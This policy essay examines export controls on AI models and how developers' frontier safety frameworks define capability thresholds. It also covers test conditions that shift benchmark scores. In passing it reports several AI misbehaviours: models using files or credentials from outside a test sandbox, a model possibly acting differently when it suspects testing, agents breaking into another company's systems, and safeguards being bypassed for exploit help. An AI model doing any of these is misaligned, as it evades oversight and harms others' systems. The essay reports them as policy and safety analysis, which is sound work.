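The entry contains no numerical threshold. It is narrow because it covers only software with all four features, and it is easy to apply because an engineer can check for them without testing anything. But the features don't measure how well the software finds a tank, so a poor program that has all four needs a licence even though an excellent one that works by another method does not. A general AI model that can recognise vehicles in a photograph would also fall outside the entry, because nobody specially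 designed it for this task.

The Bureau put the entry, numbered 0D521, in a temporary category for items the government wants to control before settling on a permanent description. Entries there last a year unless the Bureau renews them. It renewed this one while seeking agreement from other governments.

### Entry 4E091

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved from this one application to AI models in general. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warns that more capable models might help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyber operations, enable advanced military and intelligence applications, and assist in abuses such as mass surveillance.

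The new entry, 4E091, sets its threshold by training computation, at 10²⁶ operations, rather than by any of these abilities. It covers model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training that largely determine its answers. The Bureau called the 10²⁶ figure "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, 2025).

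The case for this proxy is mostly practical. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training computation correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. A common estimate for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (here meaning the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. Each token takes about two operations per weight to process and about four more to work out how the weights should change. A model with 1 trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of text would need 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, it would be just under.

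An inspector could check such a claim against the hardware. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might reach 40 percent of that rate. At that speed, 30,000 chips would need about 96 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. There is no comparable way to calculate whether a model will help someone make a pathogen.

Heim and Koessler recommend using training compute to identify models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. Entry 4E091 relied on it more heavily, because apart from the exclusions, compute alone decided whether an exporter had to apply for a licence. The exclusions, which did much to narrow the entry's scope, are listed in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, which also explains that later training, including fine-tuning, counted towards the compute total.

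| Type of model | Treatment under 4E091 |
|---|---|
| Open model, whose weights anyone can download | No licence, whatever its size |
| Closed model trained with less computation than the largest open model | No licence |
| Closed model built from an open one, with extra training of up to 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever is higher | No licence |
| Any other closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Licence for every destination, with some exceptions |

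Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It can use the exclusion if it adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is less than 10 percent, but not if it adds 4 × 10²⁵.

The exclusion for closed models trained with fewer operations than the largest open one made the threshold rise automatically, whereas each increase in the computer limit had needed a new rule. If a developer anywhere published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model below that figure would become free to export the same day. The weakness was that the exclusion compared operations rather than quality, so an inefficiently trained open model could have freed a much better closed one. A Chinese developer could also have raised the American limit by publishing a large enough model.

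The exemption for open models is harder to reconcile with the fears behind the rule. A company needed a licence to send its weights to a single foreign customer, but could publish them for everyone without one. American export law has long exempted published information, and in 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. The MTCR also exempts public information, but someone who reads published information about missiles still has to build one, whereas someone who downloads published weights has the finished model.

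The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also left remote use alone, allowing approved data centres to let customers query a model over the internet. The rule was meant to prevent copying, so if someone could extract a model's weights through an interface within six months, the operator had to restrict the interface to a narrow, well-defined set of functions and review it for security. To close another gap, the bureau claimed authority over weights that foreign companies produced on controlled chips, including fine-tuned versions and versions compressed to a lower precision.

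Gibson Dunn expected the Bureau to raise the 10²⁶ threshold over time, as it had done with computers. In January 2025 the Bureau believed that no existing model met the entry, and exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. That month, before the Bureau had raised the threshold, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the Bureau also promised to formally rescind and replace it.

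The entry stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) dates its removal to 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department had meanwhile called the 2025 rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. This criticism covered the whole rule, including its unpopular chip quotas, so it is weak evidence against the model threshold. No exporter ever had to apply for a licence under 4E091, and we can only guess whether it would have worked.

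### Rented computing power

The rule that removed 4E091 controls access to chips instead of the models trained on them. As Holland & Knight explain, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. About 760 H100s have that combined score. At the rate in the earlier example, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

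The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing work between connected sites. The 2006 limit on computers did not count clusters on ordinary networks. An exporter cannot avoid the rule by not asking about a data centre's customers, because the Bureau presumes knowledge if the data centre will not provide enough information about them. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, is exempt if the parties report it.

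This greatly changes what the Bureau counts as an export. The Bureau had previously advised that a company renting out computing power falls outside the rules because it ships nothing to its customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule is provisional, and comments are due by 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

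### What existing lists cover

Control lists already apply to some AI models, even without a dedicated entry for them. According to Kolja Brockmann's 2026 analysis for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, a model, an algorithm or a set of training data may count as software or as technology. Software needs a licence if the list describes it, or if it was specially designed or modified for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology needs one if it is "required" for a listed item to reach or exceed its controlled performance.

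Under these rules, performance thresholds written for hardware can also determine whether an AI model is controlled. Suppose an arms company trains a model on its own radar images to steer a missile on the control list. If the missile cannot reach its controlled performance without the model, the model is "required" and needs a licence. A general image-recognition model that the company downloaded as a starting point would not need one, because it has many other uses.

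Brockmann suggests looking for signs of intention at each stage of development. A basic learning algorithm rarely meets the test, since almost any model could use it. Training data is more revealing, because people select and label it for a purpose. Many arms producers collect their own data or commission it, which makes the purpose easier to prove.

The method works much less well for the models that most concern the red-lines campaign. Developers design these models for almost any use, and Brockmann accepts that controls could not cover all transfers of them without seriously disrupting trade and AI development. Models in the public domain are generally exempt. A catch-all control can still apply if a model is destined for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, but customs officers never see the transfer because it is a download. The authorities may need digital forensics to show that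 it happened, and some researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

He proposes that governments publish guidance on when a model counts as "required" and say which uses should trigger controls, possibly including fully autonomous weapons. He also suggests new list entries, with parameters, for specific sensitive technologies such as facial recognition. The satellite-image entry works this way, and the approach suits applications that engineers can describe one at a time.

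A general model can also produce controlled information for a user who never possesses the model. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published by Just Security, describes tests by the Law Reform Institute in which an expert on American arms export rules assessed answers from publicly available models. Models from four leading American developers each produced information that was probably controlled, in at least one category of military equipment. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards.

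Nobody tested the answers by building anything from them, and the institute kept the categories secret, so outsiders cannot check the result. It shows that such answers are possible, but not how useful they are. Export controls are also hard to apply to these answers. An expert may need hours to decide whether one technical document is controlled, and the decision can depend on the reader's nationality, but a model has to reply in seconds without knowing the user's nationality. The writers argue that the developer is probably the exporter, and that under American civil law it could be liable even if a user tricked the model.

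### Control by letter

In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models without adding them to a control list. Anthropic, an American developer, had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a few days earlier. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent it a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to them. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, a group that the quantum rule had largely exempted.

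According to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards, which gave users unrestricted help with finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic said it could not exclude only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

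A second letter, on 26 June, allowed some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The government published none of this in the Federal Register, where its rules normally appear.

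The letters identified the controlled items by name, as if the MTCR had listed the Scud-B instead of a range and a payload. Naming an item can be done quickly, requires no measurement, and prevents manufacturers from designing around a limit, as Nvidia had done with its chips for China. But a name does not cover the next model or a rival's model with the same ability, and other developers cannot tell from it what would lead to them receiving a letter.

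Mayer Brown also doubts the legal basis. American rules define technology as information required for another item, and the letter did not identify that item. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau had concluded that remote use of software was not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Bureau power over such access, which suggests that it does not already have it. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, yet its restrictions applied to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

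In any case, the order could delay other countries only for a limited time. In July 2026, American government evaluators judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. This comparison was general, so the gap in hacking ability may be wider or narrower.

Mayer Brown suggests that once the Commerce Department has identified the "technical parameters" of the models that concern it, it could publish them in the temporary category it used for satellite-image software. Developers would then know the limit. To address the fear behind the June letters, however, the parameter would have to reflect how well a model can attack computers once someone has bypassed its safeguards. Training computation, the only parameter the Bureau has so far tried for models, is the same whether or not the safeguards have been bypassed.

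## What AI capability thresholds measure today

AI developers have tried to define dangerous abilities more directly than by the amount of computation used to train a model, in policies that researchers call frontier safety frameworks. Each framework sets capability thresholds and specifies the safeguards or halt that should follow when a model reaches one.

Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by the end of 2025. The companies write and apply these policies themselves, but laws have begun to refer to the frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The answer depends partly on how precisely the thresholds are worded.

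A control list would need a measurable quantity for each feared capability. These are the closest candidates:

| Feared capability | Closest measurable quantity | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | How many more people complete a task with AI than without it | Percentage points |
| Cyberattack | How often a model completes an attack on a simulated network | Percent of runs |
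| Automated AI research | The pace of AI progress, compared with the pace without AI's help | Ratio |
| Autonomous replication | How many of the necessary smaller tasks a model can do | Percent of tasks |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for some of these capabilities. The only numbers in any of these thresholds are for the pace of AI progress.

### Chemical and biological weapons

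Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The company calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of these kinds.

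The footnotes to CB-2 serve part of the same purpose as the MTCR's technical notes. They describe the user as a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates. The expert whom the model replaces is one of perhaps a few hundred in the world. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the weapon must be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

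OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their thresholds differently. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the lower of two levels concerns novices who want to make a known weapon. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 concerns users with low to medium resources.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Not stated | Significant |
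| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team | The best AI models of 2023 | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | The tools of 2021 | Meaningful |
| Google DeepMind | Users with low to medium resources | Reference scenarios | Enough to raise the expected harm at a severe scale |

The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's, even if everyone agreed on the test results. The last column is also a matter of judgement in all four entries.

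The most direct measurement of uplift so far is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They split 153 novices into two groups, one with access to AI models and one with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, against 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, so the measured uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points.

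If the groups were about the same size, those percentages mean that four people succeeded in the AI group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A regulator who had set the limit at a 50 percent improvement could not have told from this result whether the models exceeded it.

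The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results came out. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". The trial's null result doesn't contradict this, because the model is much newer, but Anthropic's view of what novices can do with such a model therefore depends on other, less direct evidence.

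To test for CB-2, Anthropic has asked teams of experts to work on research scenarios with its models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Of 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. However, no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

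Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. thezvi agrees with that decision but objects that nobody outside the company knows which number would have changed it. Outsiders have two measurements, fifteen working days and 3 out of 10, but no threshold to compare them with, like an MTCR assessor who knows a missile's range but has no 300 km limit.

Uplift will also become harder to measure, because a trial needs a comparison group that works without advanced AI, and AI is spreading into ordinary tools. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, expect that historical data will soon offer no reliable baseline, so only trials with recruited participants may be able to provide one. The 2021 and 2023 baselines in the table avoid this problem in principle because they are fixed, but someone still has to find out what people could do with the tools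 available in those years.

### Cyberattacks

Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, but the company still restricts its models' cyber abilities. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it sells the same underlying model in two versions, and the generally available one, Fable 5.2, blocks requests to break into networks or write code that exploits flaws. Google DeepMind has a cyber threshold, which again depends on whether the model's help would add to expected harm at a severe scale.

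OpenAI's framework has two capability levels for each danger it tracks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High as a capability that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical as one that could open new pathways. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws. Models at High need safeguards before release, and models at Critical also need them during development.

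On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was at the Critical level. It had reached this view the night before, based on a few days of evaluations and "expert assessments". On 1 September it decided that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access.

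"Many" and "well-protected" are no more exact than the "significant distance" in the American missile directive of 1982. The threshold still disrupted OpenAI's work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that much of the company's work with Astra was on hold until it could move to more secure systems. OpenAI had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the evidence about Astra and partly because its agents had broken into another company's systems in July. A company can choose to act on a vague threshold, but an outsider would struggle to prove that it should have acted and did not.

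CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model released in November, to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. The model also helped produce working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. These figures are OpenAI's own and cover only two products, whereas the threshold concerns the number of systems.

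Anthropic's count is easier to repeat because it uses a fixed set of 1,829 published flaws. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of them, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The percentage would make a simple parameter, but it doesn't measure whether a model can exploit the flaws, and a model may have seen some of them in training. Scores are already near 90 percent, so the test will soon not be useful for distinguishing between strong models.

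The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a test closer to a real attack. It built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over only by completing 32 steps in sequence. In April 2026 it reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs. In May a later version did so in 6 of 10. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate, but neither version needed a person to guide it through the network.

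A small improvement in reliability can produce a jump like this. If *p* is the average chance of success at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole attack is

P = p³²

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 3 percent |
| 96.3 percent | 30 percent |
| 98.4 percent | 60 percent |

On this simple assumption, the later version would need to be only about 2 percentage points better at each step to finish twice as often. In practice, a model can retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others. But the table shows why a limit on completed attacks could give little warning. A model that is 90 percent reliable at each step would almost always fail the test, though it would not be far from passing.

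The simulated network had no defenders to detect the intrusion and respond. Success there is good evidence that a model can attack a weakly defended company, but weaker evidence that it can attack the well-protected systems in OpenAI's threshold. Meta's framework describes an outcome closer to the Institute's test: the automated takeover, from start to finish, of a company-sized network that follows best security practice. Engineers could build such a network and test a model against it once there was agreement on what best practice includes.

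Jackson and colleagues object that even a perfect test of this kind would measure a source of risk rather than the risk itself. They describe a method that estimates how AI affects the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. A test score helps estimate the chance of success, while experts, or language models that imitate them, estimate the rest. The result is a figure for expected damage per year, with a range of uncertainty, but it is a much less direct measurement than the test score.

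### Automated AI research

Developers have set numerical thresholds for AI systems' ability to speed up AI research. They worry that faster research could bring every other danger sooner than anyone has prepared for.

A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation rather than extra staff or computing power. The new pace must be at least twice both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also seem likely that continuing the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

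A footnote gives the arithmetic. Suppose that in a normal year, more computing power and better methods together have the same effect as multiplying the computation used in training by 9. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled if a single year brings an 81-fold increase. In general, if the normal yearly increase is *B* and the actual one is *G*, the acceleration is

a = ln(G) / ln(B)

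Doubling the researchers' productivity is not enough, because twice the effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

The baseline *B* is the weak point. It describes what would have happened without AI's help, which nobody can observe once everyone is using AI. Take a hypothetical year in which the actual increase is 76-fold:

| Assumed yearly increase without AI's help | Acceleration |
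|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.88 |
| 9-fold | 1.97 |
| 8-fold | 2.08 |

The same year falls above or below the threshold of 2, depending on whether the assessor estimates that progress without AI would have been 8-fold or 9-fold. Applying the 300 km missile range limit requires no such estimate of what would have happened under different conditions.

In 2026 Anthropic came close to its threshold for AI research. It had recently changed that threshold and the one for novel weapons, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says the report put the acceleration of research at less than a factor of 2. In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends and that the model remained well below human researchers. Both assessments meant that the threshold had not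 been met.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was allowed to read the unredacted August report. In a review published on 5 November, it concluded that the public version had understated the acceleration. METR calculated that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. According to thezvi, METR separately estimated the acceleration at about 1.9, and possibly as high as 3.

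Five days later Anthropic changed its position. In an amended filing for investors, made shortly before it was due to sell shares to the public, it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, stated that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's whole research programme. He found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

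The policy allows a decision on these grounds because it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for them would always act late. A missile's calculated range is also a forecast, but another government can repeat the calculation. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR says it was not free to share forecasts for future models.

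OpenAI also sets a numerical Critical threshold for self-improvement. As Stelling and colleagues quote it, a model reaches this level if it brings about a generation's worth of improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months. This is a fivefold acceleration measured against a fixed year, whereas Anthropic uses a twofold acceleration measured against an estimate. The fixed year makes OpenAI's threshold easier to check, as long as people agree on what a generation is, but the threshold does not separate AI's contribution from that of more money and chips.

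Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has one level for AI that has sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate and another for AI that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at comparable cost. This framework also gives no number for "substantially." If AI tripled the past rate of progress at all three companies for a year, Anthropic's threshold would be met, OpenAI's Critical threshold would not, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether the increase was substantial.

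Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy lists measures such as recording and analysing all critical AI development work, and it requires outside review of any significantly redacted risk report on such models. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, added a rule that is much easier to check. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. An inspector with access to the company's logs could verify a waiting period without measuring capability, although 14 days may be too short to make much difference.

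### Autonomous replication

A model that could copy itself to new computers and keep running there would be hard to switch off. The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists this ability as an example, but developers' thresholds for it are the least mature of the four.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for autonomous replication. The closest row in its table covers systems with enough independence, access and ability to deceive to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. OpenAI lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a research area, for which it is still developing threat models and tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes such areas as risks that are not yet well understood or lack adequate evaluation methods. Google DeepMind has levels for models that could reason their way around human control, but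 it calls them exploratory and sets no rule for acceptable risk.

The UK AI Security Institute has separately tested the abilities a model needs to replicate itself, which are obtaining money and computing power, copying its own weights, starting the copy on another machine and keeping it running. In April 2025 it published results from 20 groups of tasks that cover these abilities. In 15 of the groups, the best model then available was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. This fell to 9 groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models had trouble passing the identity checks that some services require and setting up copies that would last. By December 2025 the Institute reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent, but it still thought a model would be unlikely to replicate itself in the real world.

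An average score across separate tasks is a poor substitute for a test of the whole process. A model that does most of the tasks perfectly but can never pass an identity check would have a high average and might still be unable to replicate. A model that could also pass the check would have only a slightly higher average, but it would be more dangerous. A limit on performance at the hardest necessary task would therefore be more useful than a limit on the average, provided that testers have identified that task correctly. Even then, a model might avoid the task altogether, for instance by stealing computing power instead of renting it.

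A high score also reveals nothing about whether a model would try. Anthropic tests a related tendency by putting models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted code, and giving them problems that they can mostly solve only by getting out. Help Net Security reports the share of more than 1,800 scenarios in which each model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox:

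| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39 percent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21 percent |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 percent |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3 percent |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1 percent |

From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, capability rose while the rate fell by more than 90%, so red lines based on capability and on tendency would have ranked these models in opposite orders. The low rate for Mythos 5.2 calls for some caution. Its outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, so some of its restraint may be a response to the test.

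Replication matters mostly as a step towards losing control of an AI system, and researchers also disagree on what losing control means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the definitions in use and found that they differ on whether the AI must be more intelligent than humans and whether the loss must be permanent. They propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. They also advise governments to focus for now on where a model is deployed, which tools it can reach and what it has permission to do. An inspector can look these up, but they are conditions of use, so they cannot support a ban on the capability itself.

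### Why so few thresholds are numbers

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the team work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on quantitative capability thresholds. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying what would count as meaningful. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as requiring that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to bypass them succeed. None defined acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI came closest on severity, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions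 of dollars in damage, but it did not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

The scores are based on a framework that SaferAI's own researchers helped to design, and a company gets credit for writing a commitment down whether or not it is a good one. The scores also predate the version of Anthropic's policy that contains the current thresholds. But the finding about numbers depends little on the scoring, because anyone can read the companies' frameworks and look for numbers. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, came to the same conclusion in September 2026. They call the definitions in use "largely qualitative" and write that "meaningful uplift" points to the right danger but cannot support consistent enforcement.

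Anthropic argues that AI is developing so fast that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It therefore asks for a strong argument that a system is safe, without prescribing the argument's form. It admits that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and it thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In August it wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for each stage from research to release.

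The speed of development is a serious reason not to set fixed numbers. If a company had set its limit as a score on a 2025 test, every new model might now reach that score. Governments also had to keep raising their threshold for computers, but each unit of measurement lasted a decade or more. Tests of AI capability become outdated much faster. Uncertainty about the tests is a weaker reason for having no numbers at all, since the MTCR's members published theirs 15 years before they agreed on how to measure range.

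Relying on judgement also leaves the decision with the company that wants to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations and management decides. METR's review of Anthropic shows that outsiders can improve on this when they have access to the data, but they can only check a company's reasoning against a threshold if the threshold is clear enough for them to show that the company is wrong. METR could calculate 1.97 because the policy contained the number 2, but nobody could have calculated a comparable figure for "significantly help".

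Some legislators have set numerical thresholds for harm instead. California's law defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Investigators can count the deaths and damage after such an event, but before a release, a developer would have to estimate how likely its model is to contribute to one. Jackson and colleagues find no agreement yet on how best to do that.

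## Why one AI model can have several scores

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs reasoning tests for AI, published two scores for an OpenAI model on the same set of puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. Both scores are correct. If a government had set a limit at 80 percent, the model would have exceeded it with the second harness but not with the first.

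The MTCR's members had the same trouble with cruise missiles, whose range depends on how high they fly, until they agreed on measuring conditions in 2002. Each of those conditions has a rough counterpart in AI testing:

| Condition in the MTCR's definition of range | Counterpart in an AI test |
|---|---|
| Full load of fuel | A computing budget large enough for the model to do its best |
| The trajectory that gives the greatest range | The best harness and the best elicitation |
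| No allowance for operational restrictions | Safeguards switched off |
| Standard atmosphere, no wind | The same tasks and scoring rules for every model |

### Fuel and computing budget

A model can use more computation in a test by reasoning for longer before each step or by making more attempts. Researchers call this test-time computing. Many models have a setting for it, usually called reasoning effort, and ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels:

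| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 percent | 98.6 percent |
| Extra high | 59.3 percent | 98.4 percent |
| High | 54.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Medium | 38.6 percent | 98.4 percent |
| Low | 17.5 percent | 98.0 percent |
| None | 35.2 percent | 96.7 percent |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning effort mostly raised the score, but the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. Unlike a missile's range, which doesn't increase with less fuel, a model's score can rise with less reasoning. An assessor therefore has to test every setting, not just the highest, and keep the best result.

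Dollar cost is no better as a measure of the budget. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000, while the best run with the Standard harness cost about $26,000. The most expensive of the twelve runs cost nearly $50,000 and scored 35.2 percent.

A rule could tell assessors to raise the budget until the score stops improving. This is often possible because gains from longer reasoning typically level off, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. But a user's budget isn't fixed the way the size of a missile's tank is, so a regulator would also have to decide whose budget to assume. The choice can change which model scores highest. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that in November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led a widely used index of AI models at its maximum setting but tied with its rivals one setting lower.

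### Trajectory and harness

The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles are simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with a human player. Memory is therefore important, and the two harnesses differ mainly in what they let the model remember. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it grows too long.

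OpenAI had pointed this out about five weeks earlier. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 percent on the official test, so engineers looked at some of its games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When the engineers kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

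OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the explanation is convincing, and ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses with clear labels. Readers still mix them up, and many outlets compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the figures came from different harnesses. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake in its own launch coverage.

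Other people can also raise a model's score after its release. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, has an official score of 30.16 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source software harness, claims that the same model scores 99.95 percent with it. If that self-reported figure is even roughly right, a regulator who had cleared Opus 5 under a 50 percent limit would have been wrong by a wide margin, even though nobody had changed the model.

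A model's score can also depend on its tools. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize regards such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A regulator would have to decide whether a limit applies to the model alone or to the model with its tools, and the tools that matter may not exist yet when the model is tested.

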